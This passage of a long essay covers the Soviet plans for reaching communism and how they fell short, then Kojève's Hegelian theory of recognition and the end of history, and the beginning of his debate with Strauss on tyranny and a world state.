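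They would lose it only if the remaining disagreements were mild or technical, and a party committee's discussions in 1947 show how hard that is to arrange. *Building communism by numbers*, a study by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger based on Soviet archives, quotes the minutes of the committee, which was drafting a plan for the transition to communism. Dmitry Shepilov, a party official, wanted to begin with education, health, cinemas and resorts. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran the state planning agency, asked him: "first cinemas and sanatoriums, and then bread?" The country had no capitalists left, but the committee still disagreed about priorities, because whoever decides which things come first also decides whose needs come first. Three years later Stalin had Voznesensky shot in a purge of party officials.

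A Marxist can answer that these men were arguing about scarcity, which communism would end. Ending scarcity would settle the quarrel over bread, but people also disagree about things that more production can't supply. Engineers who want to dam a valley need the people who live there to leave. Parents disagree about what schools should teach, and citizens about how much risk to accept from a nuclear power station. Ending class society would remove one great source of conflict, perhaps the greatest, but these disputes have other causes.

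The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin raised a harder problem in 1873. He predicted that workers who became rulers would cease to be workers and would look down on the rest from the heights of the state. Marx copied passages from Bakunin's book, *Statism and Anarchy*, into a notebook and wrote his replies between them. He wrote that if Bakunin knew the position of a manager in a workers' cooperative, his nightmares about domination would vanish. But members can dismiss a cooperative's manager or leave and work elsewhere, whereas officials who run every workplace in a country control everyone's living. Marx's answer works only if citizens can remove those officials. He had praised the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government of 1871, for making its delegates removable and paying them workmen's wages.

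### Lenin, Stalin and the state that stayed

Vladimir Lenin built *The State and Revolution* on these texts in the summer of 1917, a few months before his party seized power. He called the lower phase socialism and kept the word communism for the higher one. Like Marx, he wanted officials to earn a worker's pay and workers to be able to recall them. He admitted individuals would still commit offences, but thought the people could deal with them without a special force, as a civilized crowd steps in to stop a scuffle. He declined to say how long the withering away would take, because nobody had the evidence to answer.

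Lenin's successors were less cautious. Presenting a new constitution in 1936, Stalin announced that the exploiting classes had disappeared and that the Soviet Union had largely achieved socialism. He said that only two friendly classes remained, workers and collective farmers, along with an educated stratum drawn from both. By Engels's reasoning, the state should then have begun to shrink. Instead, the police shot about 680,000 people for political crimes in 1937 and 1938, while Stalin taught that the class struggle grows sharper as socialism advances.

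Stalin's private view of the stateless future is recorded in the archives. In 1935 he told his colleague Viacheslav Molotov that a constitution should record what the country had achieved and a party programme what it was still trying to achieve. When Dmitry Manuilsky, an official of the Communist International, drafted a party programme in 1938, he included Engels's prediction that the machinery of the state would end up in a museum beside the spinning wheel and the bronze axe. Stalin twice wrote "Ha-ha-ha" in the margin. Fokin and colleagues take this as the point at which Soviet leaders put military security ahead of the utopian part of Marxism. One note may be too little evidence for that, but in 1939 Stalin told a party congress that the state would remain even under communism unless the capitalist encirclement had ended.

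### The programme of 1961

Nikita Khrushchev revived the project after Stalin's death. About a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians worked on a draft at a sanatorium outside Moscow and took most of their figures from a long-range plan that state economists had prepared in 1960. Khrushchev dictated forty-six pages of changes. He warned against promises that "we will not be able to keep", yet insisted that Soviet output per person would pass the American level by 1970. Newspapers published the draft, almost 44 million people attended meetings about it, and a party congress adopted it on 31 October 1961.

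Sandle (2005), in *Drafting the Third Party Programme*, ranks the programme as the most high-profile ideological statement of the post-Stalin era. It ended with the pledge that the present generation of Soviet people would live under communism. A contemporary Soviet booklet, *Soviet People are building a new society*, quotes the programme's definition of communism as a classless system with a single form of public ownership and full social equality.

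The Soviet Union planned first to match the leading capitalist countries in productivity and output per person, with the social changes to follow. By 1980 families were to have free housing and public transport, and public funds would cover much of the rest of their consumption. The party kept the state, now calling it a "state of the whole people". Chinese communists attacked the phrase as a betrayal of Marx, and the criticism had some basis, because for Marx and Engels a state always serves one class against another. The programme's *Moral Code of the Builder of Communism* (1961) also kept the rule "he who does not work shall not eat", which belongs to the lower phase of communism.

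Soviet planners intended to distribute goods according to need, but they defined the needs themselves, as numerical targets. According to Fokin and colleagues, they set scientific norms under which meat consumption would rise from about 32 kilograms a person in 1958 to 85 by 1975, and fruit from 10 kilograms to 106 by 1980. They planned washing machines for most families and also a sevenfold expansion of public laundries, dry cleaners and canteens, without deciding whether people would wash their clothes at home. The norms set out what citizens ought to want and made no allowance for citizens who wanted something else.

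### The targets and the results

The CIA analysed the plan within a week of Khrushchev's speech to the congress. *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* (1961) put Soviet industrial output at about 42 per cent of the American level in 1960. Khrushchev planned growth of 9 to 10 per cent a year, which would multiply output by about 2.5 in a decade and take it past America's 1960 level by 1970. But if American industry grew by 4.5 per cent a year, Soviet output would still be only about two-thirds of the American level in 1970 and would not match it until around 1980.

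The analysts also found that the plan could not deliver what Khrushchev had promised consumers. Consumer goods were to grow fivefold while industry as a whole grew sixfold, so their share of industrial output would fall. The analysts calculated that even if the country met every target, the average Soviet standard of living in 1980 would be slightly more than half the American level of 1960. The free services would also help people less than the promise suggested, because in 1960 people spent only a little over a tenth of their budgets on them. The CIA concluded that Soviet industry might well reach its broad goal but that agriculture and consumption almost certainly would not reach theirs.

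The table sets some of Khrushchev's 1980 targets, as the analysts listed them, beside the output that official Soviet yearbooks later reported.

| Product | 1960 | Target for 1980 | Reported output in 1980 | Share of the lower target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (billion kWh) | 292 | 2,700–3,000 | 1,294 | 48% |
| Steel (million tonnes) | 65 | 250 | 148 | 59% |
| Oil (million tonnes) | 148 | 690–710 | 603 | 87% |
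| Natural gas (billion cubic metres) | 47 | 680–720 | 435 | 64% |
| Meat (million tonnes) | 8.7 | 30–32 | 15.1 | 50% |
| Milk (million tonnes) | 61.7 | 170–180 | 90.9 | 53% |

The shortfall had appeared by 1970, when the Soviet Union made 116 million tonnes of steel against a target of 145 million. Diets improved, but according to the yearbooks for 1980, people consumed an average of 58 kilograms of meat and 38 of fruit, far below the norms. Sugar, at 44 kilograms, was one of the few foods to reach its target.

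By 1980 the Soviet Union produced more steel and oil than the United States, which was part of what Khrushchev had set out to achieve, but this made little difference to living standards. The programme's central promise was to overtake America in output per person. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Soviet output per person at about 35 per cent of the American level in 1960, 37 per cent in 1970 and 35 per cent in 1980.

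All such comparisons depend on prices. As the CIA's *Rubles Versus Dollars* explains, each country tends to produce more of the goods that are relatively cheap there. Machine tools were cheap in the Soviet Union and meat was expensive. Dollar prices put a high value on the machine tools that Soviet factories made in quantity. They therefore make Soviet output look larger, while rouble prices make American output look larger. The CIA's later estimates put total Soviet output in the 1970s and 1980s at between half and three-fifths of the American total, and many economists have since thought that too high.

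Growth faltered almost immediately. Time magazine reported a CIA analysis that put it below 2.5 per cent a year in 1962 and 1963. The Congressional Research Service (1983) describes an economy that grew faster than those of most industrial countries in the 1950s, then slowed continuously over the next two decades. In the 1930s and 1950s, planners had raised output by building factories and moving peasants into them. When spare labour ran short, growth had to come from better methods, but managers whose bonuses depended on monthly output had little reason to interrupt production to try them. Farming did worse. A 1975 newspaper report, *Russians lower economic aims*, noted that the grain harvest had fallen short of 200 million tonnes in four of the previous five years, while the programme had called for about 300 million by 1980.

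### Developed socialism, revision and collapse

Khrushchev lost power in 1964. His successors cut the targets but did not withdraw the programme. In 1966 the new premier, Aleksei Kosygin, planned for national income in 1970 to be 85 per cent above its 1960 level, which Time called only half of Khrushchev's goal. The next year the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, began to speak of "developed socialism", a long stage the country had to pass through before communism. The phrase entered the constitution of 1977. It let the party claim progress along Marx's path without saying when the country would reach communism.

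In February 1981, with the deadline just past, Brezhnev told a party congress that the programme needed revision. According to *Kremlin efficiency call*, a news report of the time, he did not directly mention the pledge to overtake the United States. The party finished the revision in 1986. In the new text, it maintained that socialism "became a reality" and that the country had entered developed socialism, but it set no date for communism.

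Fokin and colleagues argue that the published targets made reform harder, because leaders who had staked their authority on cheap, plentiful food could not easily raise its price or move money elsewhere. The government had learned early that raising prices was dangerous. In June 1962, eight months after the congress, it raised meat and butter prices, and soldiers shot dead more than twenty people when striking workers marched in the southern city of Novocherkassk. By the 1980s the state was spending enormous sums to hold food prices down, and shoppers queued for meat priced below its production cost.

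The last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, loosened censorship and allowed contested elections, and the party gave up its legal monopoly of power in 1990. Fifteen independent states replaced the Soviet Union at the end of 1991. Historians disagree about how much to blame the stagnant economy, the fall in oil prices after 1985, the national movements in the republics and Gorbachev's own decisions. Few think the country would have broken up in 1991 without Gorbachev's decisions, so economic failure alone does not explain the collapse.

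### Does the Soviet failure refute Marx?

The argument that the Soviet failure counts against Marx's theory starts with the abolition of private ownership of industry, which the state maintained for six decades. Engels had predicted that the state would then fade, but it grew, and its officials gained powers and privileges of their own, much as Bakunin had warned. In *The New Class* (1957), Milovan Djilas, a former vice-president of communist Yugoslavia, argued that these officials were a new ruling class because they controlled the nationalized property and lived off it. Similar governments in countries as different as China, Cuba and East Germany also produced powerful states, so Russia's history cannot fully explain the outcome.

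Marx's defenders reply that the Soviet Union never met his conditions. In his 1859 preface, Marx wrote that new relations of production never appear "before the material conditions for their existence have matured" in the old society. In *The German Ideology*, he and Engels warned that without highly developed production, common ownership would only spread poverty to everyone, and the struggle for necessities would begin again. They also thought communism was possible only if the leading nations acted together. In 1882 they wrote that Russia's village communes could be a starting point for communism if revolution in the West came to Russia's aid. Russia in 1917 was a mostly peasant country, and the German revolution that Lenin counted on failed.

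This defence is more credible because Marxists had predicted the outcome long before 1991. Georgy Plekhanov, later Lenin's co-author on the party's first programme, warned in the 1880s that a premature seizure of power could restore tsarist despotism in communist form. Karl Kautsky, the leading German Marxist of his day, made a similar case against the Bolsheviks in 1918. In the 2000 edition of his book, Cohen went further, suggesting that the Soviet failure could count as a triumph for Marx's theory of history, since a success would have contradicted it. The collapse even partly fits the 1859 account, because central planning had become a fetter on production. But according to the theory, a higher form of society should have followed, and the fifteen successor states turned to capitalism.

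The defence explains the early years much better than the later ones. On Maddison's estimates, Russian output per person just before the First World War was less than half of Britain's in 1870, when Marx considered England the country most ripe for a workers' revolution. By 1980 Soviet output per person was about twice that British figure. If England was nearly rich enough in 1870, the Soviet Union had become more than rich enough, yet its state showed no sign of withering away. Defenders can still point to the hostile powers around it and to the workers' lack of any say in how officials ran the factories. The second point is stronger, but it gives up the idea that common ownership and rising output would be mostly sufficient. It makes democratic control a separate condition, which is close to what Bakunin's objection implied.

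The wealthy capitalist countries are a more serious difficulty for Marx than the Soviet Union. They had the industry and the large working class that his theory requires, yet none of them had the revolution he expected. Workers there won votes, unions, pensions and rising wages. A Marxist can reply that capitalism has not yet developed all the productive forces it has room for, but nobody can tell in advance when it will have done so, and the lack of a revolution by any given date therefore can't disprove the prediction. Kojève instead concluded from this prosperity that, from a certain point of view, the United States had already reached the final stage of Marx's communism.

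## Kojève's universal and homogeneous state

Kojève's remark about America comes late in an argument he began in a Paris seminar. From 1933 to 1939 he taught Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* at the École Pratique des Hautes Études, a research school, after agreeing to stand in for Koyré for one year. Jeff Love (2018), in *The Black Circle*, lists the surrealist André Breton, the writer Georges Bataille, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty among his listeners. Rutkevich (2023) notes in *Alexandre Kojève* that most of the audience had not read Hegel, could not read German and had no usable French translation, so they could hardly check what he told them. Another listener, the novelist Raymond Queneau, published the lectures in 1947.

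The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève* describes the lectures as a reading of Hegel through Marx and Heidegger. Kojève took from Hegel the idea that conflict drives history towards a final reconciliation. He took from Marx the idea that people make themselves and their world through work, without help from God or a cosmic mind, and from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea that human beings differ from everything else because they know they will die. Kojève had known the fear of death himself. According to Rutkevich, peasants killed his stepfather in 1917 while robbing the family estate, and the Bolshevik secret police later held Kojève on death row for three days.

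### Desire and the fight to the death

Kojève starts from a difference between animal and human desire. A hungry animal wants food, and its wants serve only to keep it alive. Human beings also want things that do their bodies no good, such as a medal or an enemy's flag, because other people want them. Kojève concludes that human desire is fundamentally a desire for another person's desire. In *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (1969), the English translation of his lectures, he explains that someone with this desire wants to be what the other person values, and so wants recognition.

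This desire leads to violence because every animal puts its own survival first. A creature can show that it cares about something more than survival only by risking its life, and Kojève thinks that people become human by taking this risk. When two people each demand recognition and neither will yield, they fight. But if either dies, the survivor goes unrecognized, because the dead cannot recognize anyone. As the French Hegel scholar Hyppolite (1973) remarks in *Studies on Marx and Hegel*, a war on these terms would end because no combatants would be left. History can therefore begin only if one of the two fears death more than he wants recognition, gives in and becomes the other's slave.

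Kojève has no evidence that the fight for recognition took place and does not claim to have any. He reconstructs what must have happened for there to be masters and slaves. The weakest step is the assumption that people demand recognition before they are willing to give it, since parents and children, or friends, value one another without a fight. Kojève answered that love values a person for being who he is, and reaches only a few people. He was interested in recognition that must be won by action and granted by strangers.

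The master wants another human being to acknowledge him, but his victory is nearly worthless because the only person who does so is someone he regards as little better than a tool. In Kojève's words, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "he is recognized by someone whom he does not recognize".

Masters could seek recognition from one another, as citizens of a Greek city did. Kojève accepts that they received it, but only as warriors ready to die for the city, a role any other brave man could have filled. Each man's particular qualities counted only in his family, which valued him for himself and not for his deeds. This reply requires masters to be idle except in war. It works for Sparta, but it is less convincing for Athens, where many masters were also active in peacetime. Sophocles, for example, won prizes for his plays, and Phidias was famous for his sculpture.

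The slave has the better future because he works. A slave who cooks for his master has to control his own hunger, and he learns how fire changes meat. Over generations, slaves acquire skills, then techniques, then the sciences that grow out of them, while the masters consume what the slaves make. *Introduction to the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* (Riley, 1981) quotes Kojève's view that work is education in two senses, because it makes the world more human and also forms the worker. The slave has also felt the terror of death, which taught him that no position is secure. This gives him reason to want a different world, and his work gives him the knowledge to build one.

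### From equality in heaven to Napoleon

According to Kojève, slaves do not rebel at once, because they first find ways to live with their condition. The Stoic tells himself that his thoughts are free whether he sits on a throne or wears chains, but this leaves him with nothing to do, and he grows bored. The sceptic denies that the world is real but still has to work in it. The Christian admits that people are unequal on earth but believes they are equal before God.

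Christianity matters most to the argument because it gives every individual absolute worth, whatever his birth. But it puts that equality in heaven and makes everyone the servant of a new master, God. Kojève, an atheist, thought that people could have the same equality on earth only if they gave up God and the afterlife and accepted that they would die. He saw the French Revolution as the attempt to achieve that equality on earth.

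The revolutionaries came largely from the middle class, whose members had no masters but were not free either, because they worked for the sake of their own capital. They had also never risked their lives for recognition. Kojève thought that Robespierre's Terror supplied this risk, because anyone might go to the guillotine and so everyone had to face death as the first masters had. He did not expect the old masters to be persuaded, and held that in the final struggle "the master is simply killed" (quoted in Geoff Boucher's paper for the "Legacy of Hegel" seminar, 1998).

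Napoleon turned the result into a state. His conscripts worked in peacetime and fought in war, combining the once separate roles of slave and master. Under his Civil Code of 1804, a man's rights no longer depended on his birth. Kojève called this new person, who is neither master nor slave, the citizen. But the Code also required wives to obey their husbands, and Napoleon had restored colonial slavery in 1802, so his state fell well short of recognizing everyone.

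In Kojève's account, Napoleon completed history by his actions without understanding what he had done. The last role belonged to Hegel, who did understand it and was finishing the *Phenomenology* as the French army reached Jena. Kojève describes history as a long "discussion" that people conduct with clubs and cannon, and with hammers and machines, instead of words. Hegel could sit in the shade of a tree and describe the outcome, because others had already done the fighting and the work. Kojève compares such a wise man to a perfectly flat mirror.

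The argument is circular, however. Like Koyré, Kojève holds that nobody could know the truth about history until it was complete. He also holds that Hegel knew the truth, and concludes that history must have been complete by 1807. A reader who doubts that Hegel's system is the final truth has no reason to accept the conclusion.

It matters whether history has ended because Kojève uses its end to judge everything that came before. Stoekl (1994), in *'Round Dusk*, quotes his claims that every action is a kind of crime against the existing order and that "Success absolves crime" by creating a new reality that lasts. Kojève adds that one can tell what has lasted only when history is complete. If it isn't complete, by his reasoning nobody can yet excuse the Terror or any later terror.

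### Why it must be universal and homogeneous

Kojève's final order is "universal" because it is a single worldwide state, and "homogeneous" because it has no classes or other inherited ranks. The state gives no legal or political weight to family, class, race or nationality, though citizens can still differ in dress and hobbies.

Kojève's first reason is that states change their political order because they lose a war or because one class overthrows another. A state that covers the whole world has no foreign enemy, and a state without classes has no class to overthrow. The state needs both features, because a classless state with hostile neighbours could lose a war, and a world state with a ruling class could face a revolution.

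His second reason concerns recognition. If I live in one country among many, its laws recognize me as French or Japanese, and people across the border may regard me as nobody. If I belong to a class, others respect or despise me as a nobleman or a labourer. In the final state, everyone recognizes me as a human being, and I recognize them in return. Besides equal treatment, Kojève required the final society to recognize "the strictly particular, personal, individual value of each" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The law is supposed to provide this by giving all citizens the same rights and opening every post to them.

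Kojève judges whether a state is final by whether its citizens are fully satisfied. Dissatisfied people try to change the world they find, and history goes on if enough of them do so, whereas fully satisfied people have no motive to change anything. Kojève therefore claims finality, convergence and permanence together, since he thinks the right principle arrived in 1806, the rest of the world has to adopt it, and satisfied citizens will keep it.

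In his lectures, Kojève weakened the claim that the universal state satisfies its citizens. He said that, strictly speaking, only the head of state is fully satisfied, because only he receives everyone's recognition for what he personally does. Other citizens are satisfied "potentially", because any of them could become head of state. But nearly all of them never will, so this possibility offers little to someone who wants recognition for his own achievements. Kojève's legal equality gives citizens the same standing, which is valuable, but it does not show that anyone admires them as individuals.

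The causal argument has gaps too. A world state could still break up, as the Soviet Union did, if the people of one region wanted their own government. Kojève would call such national feeling a leftover from the past. He may be right, but he has to show that it will fade, and the existence of a single state does not show that.

### The disappearance of man

In a footnote written in 1946 and printed in the first edition, Kojève concluded that man disappears at the end of history. Humans live on as animals in harmony with nature, but nobody acts to overturn the world, so there are no more wars or revolutions. Philosophy also ends, because people who no longer change need not revise their basic ideas. Everything else remains, including "art, love, play". Stoekl compares this world to a vast Southern California, and Kojève himself connected it with Marx's kingdom of freedom, in which people work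 as little as possible.

This conclusion follows from Kojève's definition of being human as "negating the given", which means refusing to accept the world or oneself as one finds them, and changing them by fighting or working. Nature simply is what it is, and humanity is an absence within it. Kojève compares nature to the gold of a ring and humanity to the hole in the middle. The hole is as essential to the ring as the gold, but it is nothing in itself and exists only because of the gold around it. If someone filled the hole, the gold would still be there but the ring would not. In the same way, people who stopped negating would go on living as animals.

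In the "Note to the Second Edition", added after a trip to Japan in 1959, Kojève criticized his own earlier footnote. If man becomes an animal again, he wrote, then art, love and play must become animal too. People would put up buildings as birds build nests and give concerts like frogs and cicadas. They would be "content", but one could not call them happy. They would also stop speaking in the full sense and would react to sounds as bees react to each other's signals. Nobody would then understand the world or himself, so the wisdom that was supposed to complete history would disappear when history ended.

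This self-criticism is fair. In 1946 Kojève had kept the pleasant parts of human life while removing the capacity that, according to his theory, makes them human. Rather than drop the theory, he looked for people who had nothing left to fight for and were still plainly not animals.

### Stalin, America and Japan

By then Kojève had already changed his mind more than once about who had ended history, or where. In the lectures he named Napoleon, though Rutkevich argues that Stalin, with his five-year plans and his terror, was behind the figure of the revolutionary emperor. Kojève was more open in the late 1930s when, according to Weslati's *Kojève's Letter to Stalin*, he remarked that Stalin, not Napoleon, had ended history.

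The idea had some logic, since Stalin had just declared that the exploiting classes were gone. But Stalin's police were shooting hundreds of thousands of people at the time, and a state that kills citizens to meet quotas recognizes nobody's individual worth. Kojève could overlook this only because his theory treated terror as a necessary step toward the final state.

By his own account, Kojève realized in 1948 that the end of history was already present and that Hegel had been right to place it at the Battle of Jena. Everything since then had been an "extension in space" of what Robespierre and Napoleon had begun. Even the two world wars, in his view, had only brought backward provinces into line with the most advanced parts of Europe. His examples included the Soviet and Chinese revolutions, the independence of Togoland, a small West African territory, and "the democratization of imperial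 Germany (by way of Hitlerism)". The last example shows how little could count as evidence against his thesis. West Germany did become a democracy, but only after the Allies had defeated Hitler, and if they had lost, Kojève could have called that result an extension of Jena too.

Kojève's new model was the United States, which he visited several times between 1948 and 1958. He thought that its workers could already buy more or less what they liked without overworking. He explained why in a talk in Düsseldorf in January 1957, which Jacobs (2023) discusses in *Introduction to Alexandre Kojève's "Moscow, August 1957"*. Marx had described a capitalism that kept wages at subsistence level to invest the rest. Henry Ford paid his workers enough to buy cars, so Kojève called him the century's only great and authentic Marxist. Ford had in effect removed the misery that was supposed to cause the revolution.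 Kojève argued that the old capitalism survived in only one industrial country, Soviet Russia, where the state kept workers poor to build factories and called this socialism.

Kojève went to Moscow that August, and in September he wrote a confidential report, "Moscow, August 1957", for colleagues at the French economics ministry. He described Soviet culture as a simplified copy of French civilization that had stopped developing around 1890 and was fit for the mind of a twelve-year-old. He compared the average Russian to an inhabitant of Oklahoma who ignores the rest of the world, except that the Russian knew provincial France was more advanced than Moscow. He also wrote that Russia had industrialized less violently than western Europe, a claim that is very hard to defend given the famine of 1932–33, which killed millions.

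Kojève thought politics had already ended in Russia. Two years earlier he had written to the German jurist Carl Schmitt that communists and anti-communists there wanted the same thing, to live well and in peace. In his view they disagreed only about how fast to get there, and for that they needed "just an administration". Engels had predicted that the state would give way to the management of things, and Kojève thought this was happening without the help of communism.

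In Moscow Kojève concluded that the Communist Party no longer existed as a political force. He also predicted that Khrushchev would fall and that a more bourgeois politician or an army marshal would replace him. Khrushchev did fall seven years later, but the party's leaders removed him and chose one of their own, Brezhnev, who held power for eighteen years. The party stayed in power until 1991.

After these journeys Kojève wrote that Russians and Chinese were just Americans who were still poor but were quickly getting richer. Russians did grow richer, but they did not catch up over the next two decades. His picture of America was also too generous. In 1959 more than a fifth of Americans lived below the official poverty line, and officials in much of the South kept black citizens from voting. More seriously, he judged America by what people could buy, although his own test for the final state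 was whether it satisfied people by recognizing them.

Japan made him change his mind again. He thought the country had lived at the end of history for almost three centuries, since Toyotomi Hideyoshi, a ruler born a commoner, and his successor Tokugawa Ieyasu had ended its civil wars and closed it to foreigners. Its nobles no longer risked their lives and did not work, so by his theory they should have turned into animals. Instead they had developed the Noh theatre, the tea ceremony and flower arranging. Kojève called this snobbery, meaning strict obedience to forms that serve no purpose beyond themselves. A tea master, for example, spends years learning how to turn a bowl, which does not affect the taste of the tea.

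Kojève thought that snobbery had created a stricter discipline than war or forced labour had. He claimed that any Japanese person could even commit suicide for the sake of form alone, with an aeroplane or a torpedo in place of the samurai's sword. In his view, people who lived like this would stay human, since "no animal can be a snob". He expected the West, including Russia, to become more Japanese.

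Japan fails both of Kojève's conditions. It was not universal, because its peace depended on keeping foreigners out. It was not homogeneous, because Hideyoshi had disarmed the peasants and fixed the division between them and the warriors, and Kojève himself notes that inequality persisted. The peace also ended after about two and a half centuries, when American warships arrived in 1853. Within a century Japan had been through a civil war and had fought China, Russia and the United States. The suicide pilots of 1944 and 1945 are an especially bad example of empty form, because they died on their commanders' orders in a war for their country.

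Stoekl also objects that if the Japanese were already living after history a hundred years before Hegel's birth, then neither Napoleon nor Hegel was needed to end it, and the wise man who understands everything plays no part.

Still, the Japanese example shows that people can live by exacting standards that have no political aim, even if we can learn little about states from it. Chess players and figure skaters live this way too, and nobody thinks their behavior is merely animal. They are good evidence against the worry that peace and plenty would leave people with nothing but appetite.

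### One episode or the engine of history

Hegel scholars have objected that Kojève built a theory of all history on the passage about master and slave, which takes up about nine pages of the *Phenomenology* and comes long before Hegel reaches the Greek city and the French Revolution. Rutkevich makes this objection and also complains that Kojève credits Hegel with doctrines that other people invented decades later. According to *Desire for Hegel* (2024), Kojève's reading brings Hegel's idea of the self close to Nietzsche's.

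Hegel's other writings support the objection. In his *Encyclopaedia*, Hegel says that states outwardly began with the fight for recognition and submission to a master, but that these are not the principle on which states rest. He adds in his lectures that such fights belong to a state of nature, because in a civil society the law already recognizes people. Kojève also added Napoleon's role. *Notes on A. Kojève's "Hegelian Concepts" and G. Bataille's "Letter to X"* points out that Hegel does not mention Napoleon in the pages on evil and forgiveness that Kojève reads as being about him. In those pages, two people confess their faults and are reconciled without either having to kill or enslave the other. Hegel also rejected a world state, which Kojève presented as Hegel's conclusion.

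Love reports that Robert Pippin finds Kojève's reading of Hegel tendentious, while his colleague Michael Forster thinks it broadly justified on its own terms. In a 1948 letter to the Vietnamese philosopher Tran Duc Thao, Kojève wrote that what Hegel had meant mattered little to him. He said he had given a course on human nature, using Hegel's texts to say what he thought true and leaving out what he thought mistaken.

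This reply makes the accuracy of his reading unimportant, but it also means that he can't rely on Hegel's authority. The theory then has to explain history by itself, which it does with mixed success. The best case for it is the revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where enslaved people rose in 1791 and risked death rather than return to slavery. They won independence in 1804 after defeating an army sent by Napoleon, who was on the masters' side. If history ended when slaves made themselves citizens, it ended at least as clearly in Saint-Domingue as at Jena.

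Much else in history has little to do with recognition. The Black Death raised wages in western Europe by killing so many workers, and smallpox did more than any battle to destroy the Aztec and Inca empires. Kojève can explain the growth of technology, because he held that work drives history alongside the fight for recognition. But that brings him close to Marx, and it leaves open whether people work mainly for recognition or because they are hungry. The desire for recognition explains well why people who have enough to eat still demand rights, but it explains other things poorly.

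### Whether a satisfied person is still human

A second objection is that, even if the theory is true, the final state could not fully satisfy human beings. If people are human only while they negate the given, and negate it only while they are dissatisfied, then a state that fully satisfied them would end their humanity. If they remained human, they would remain dissatisfied, and history could start again.

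In a letter to Kojève in December 1937, Bataille was willing to suppose that history was over, but he asked what would happen to a person's power to negate once there was nothing left to do. He thought it would survive as "unemployed negativity". He offered his own life, which he called an open wound, as a refutation of Hegel's closed system.

Kojève's snob is in effect an answer to Bataille, since snobbery gives unemployed negativity an outlet. The snob opposes himself to nature and to other people but no longer tries to change the world. However, as Stoekl notes, snobs want others to recognize them. Some flower arrangements, for example, are better than others, and most competitors will lose. Snobs would stay human, but not all would be satisfied, and nothing in the theory prevents a disappointed snob from turning to politics.

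Kojève's definition of humanity is easier to reject. A carpenter who turns a tree into a table negates the given, as does a teacher who helps a child to read, and the final state would still need both. If such ordinary work is enough to make people human, then man does not disappear when wars and revolutions stop. If only fighting and revolution are enough, then most people who ever lived were barely human. Few readers will want to accept that, but according to Literary Hub's *What Does It Mean to Be Human According to Philosopher Alexandre Kojève*, Kojève accepted something close to it, since he thought that people had negated themselves, and so had been recognized as human, to different degrees.

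Love offers a third reply, that the disappearance of man was the goal. He traces the idea to Russian religious thinkers such as Vladimir Soloviev, the subject of Kojève's doctoral thesis, who hoped that people would free themselves from suffering by giving up the self. On this reading, history is the long mistake of people who cling to their own survival, and they become free when they stop. This makes the lectures more consistent and explains why Kojève could write so calmly about the annihilation of man. But the slave fought and worked for thousands of years to have others acknowledge his particular worth, not to lose himself, and Kojève had promised that the final state would give him that acknowledgment.

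## The Strauss–Kojève debate on tyranny and a world state

Leo Strauss used the disappearance of man as an argument against the final state. Strauss (1899–1973), a German-Jewish political philosopher who settled in the United States, had known Kojève since they were young men in Germany. He doubted that a worldwide state would satisfy its citizens and asked where the dissatisfied could go once no other country existed.

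### A poet advises a tyrant

The public exchange began with Strauss's *On Tyranny* (1948), a commentary on the *Hiero*, a short dialogue by Socrates' follower Xenophon. The poet Simonides visits Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, and asks how a ruler's life compares with a private citizen's. Hiero answers that his is worse because he is afraid to travel to the festivals, trusts nobody, and can't enjoy praise that people offer out of fear. He says a tyrant has more to gain than anyone from hanging himself.

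Simonides tells Hiero how to make his subjects love him. He should hand out prizes himself and leave punishments to others, use his bodyguard to protect the citizens, and spend his money on the city instead of his palace. Then he would be happy without being envied. The dialogue ends without a reply from Hiero.

In the passage that Contemporary Thinkers' *On Tyranny* reprints, Strauss attributes to Xenophon the view that rule by a tyrant who listens to wise advisers is better in principle than the rule of law, but hardly ever possible in practice. Strauss thought this view was dangerous and that Xenophon expressed it carefully. Xenophon names no real tyrant who was both beneficent and happy, and he has a foreigner praise tyranny in private. Strauss concluded that Xenophon was raising a question about law rather than proposing tyranny, because anyone who accepts the view can no longer believe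 that democracy is the best political order without qualification.

Strauss also had the tyrants of his own century in mind. In his *Restatement on Xenophon's Hiero*, he writes that a social science that cannot speak of tyranny as confidently as medicine speaks of cancer cannot understand society. He thought modern tyrants differ from ancient ones because they have modern science and can spread a simplified philosophy among the whole population.

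Kojève reviewed Strauss's *On Tyranny* in the French journal *Critique* in 1950, in an essay he later called "Tyranny and Wisdom". Strauss answered with the "Restatement", and a French volume of 1954 printed both pieces with Strauss's original commentary. The letters between the two men were found later. When the historian Roth asked Kojève's widow whether she had any from Strauss, she told him that other scholars had already studied the papers thoroughly, but the next day she had a stack of Strauss's letters ready for him.

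### Kojève's case

Kojève thought Hiero had the same problem as the master who wins the fight to the death, because he does not respect the people who honour him. According to Frost (2023), in *Global Governance and Justice*, Kojève thought that a ruler who wants real recognition needs as many people as possible who are free to give it. Such a ruler will therefore free slaves, emancipate women, make children less dependent on their families, and reduce the number of criminals and mentally ill people. He will also raise the wealth and education of everyone else. He has no reason to stop at the border, because foreigners can recognize him too. Kojève concluded that a ruler will be fully satisfied only at the head of the universal and homogeneous state.

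This account describes what a ruler would do if he understood his own desire, and few rulers seem to understand it. Stalin had poets praise him while he filled the labour camps, and he showed no sign of missing the esteem of free people. Other rulers have wanted their own nation's admiration and despised other nations.

Kojève made a parallel argument about philosophers. A thinker who tells nobody his ideas can't distinguish himself from a madman, since madmen also feel certain, for example that they are Napoleon. If he persuades a few friends, he has shown that he is not mad, but they may share a prejudice. He must therefore address more and more people. Kojève thought that only political success could finally settle whether a philosopher's ideas were true, because it would show whether people could live by them.

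Kojève's argument that history tests ideas has some force when the ideas are political. The Soviet Union, for example, tested Bakunin's objection to Marx more thoroughly than academic debate could have. But a government can impose a false idea for years. From 1948 the Soviet state enforced the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's mistaken theory of heredity, and biologists who disagreed lost their posts. Kojève could reply that the theory did not last, but a philosopher has to know whether his ideas are true before history ends.

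Kojève used the same argument to show that politics carries out philosophical ideas. His two main examples were Alexander the Great, a pupil of Aristotle who tried to found an empire without fixed divisions between peoples, and St Paul, who taught that all believers are equal before God. Kojève combined Alexander's universal state with Paul's equality and regarded the result as the last political idea that philosophy had left for statesmen to carry out.

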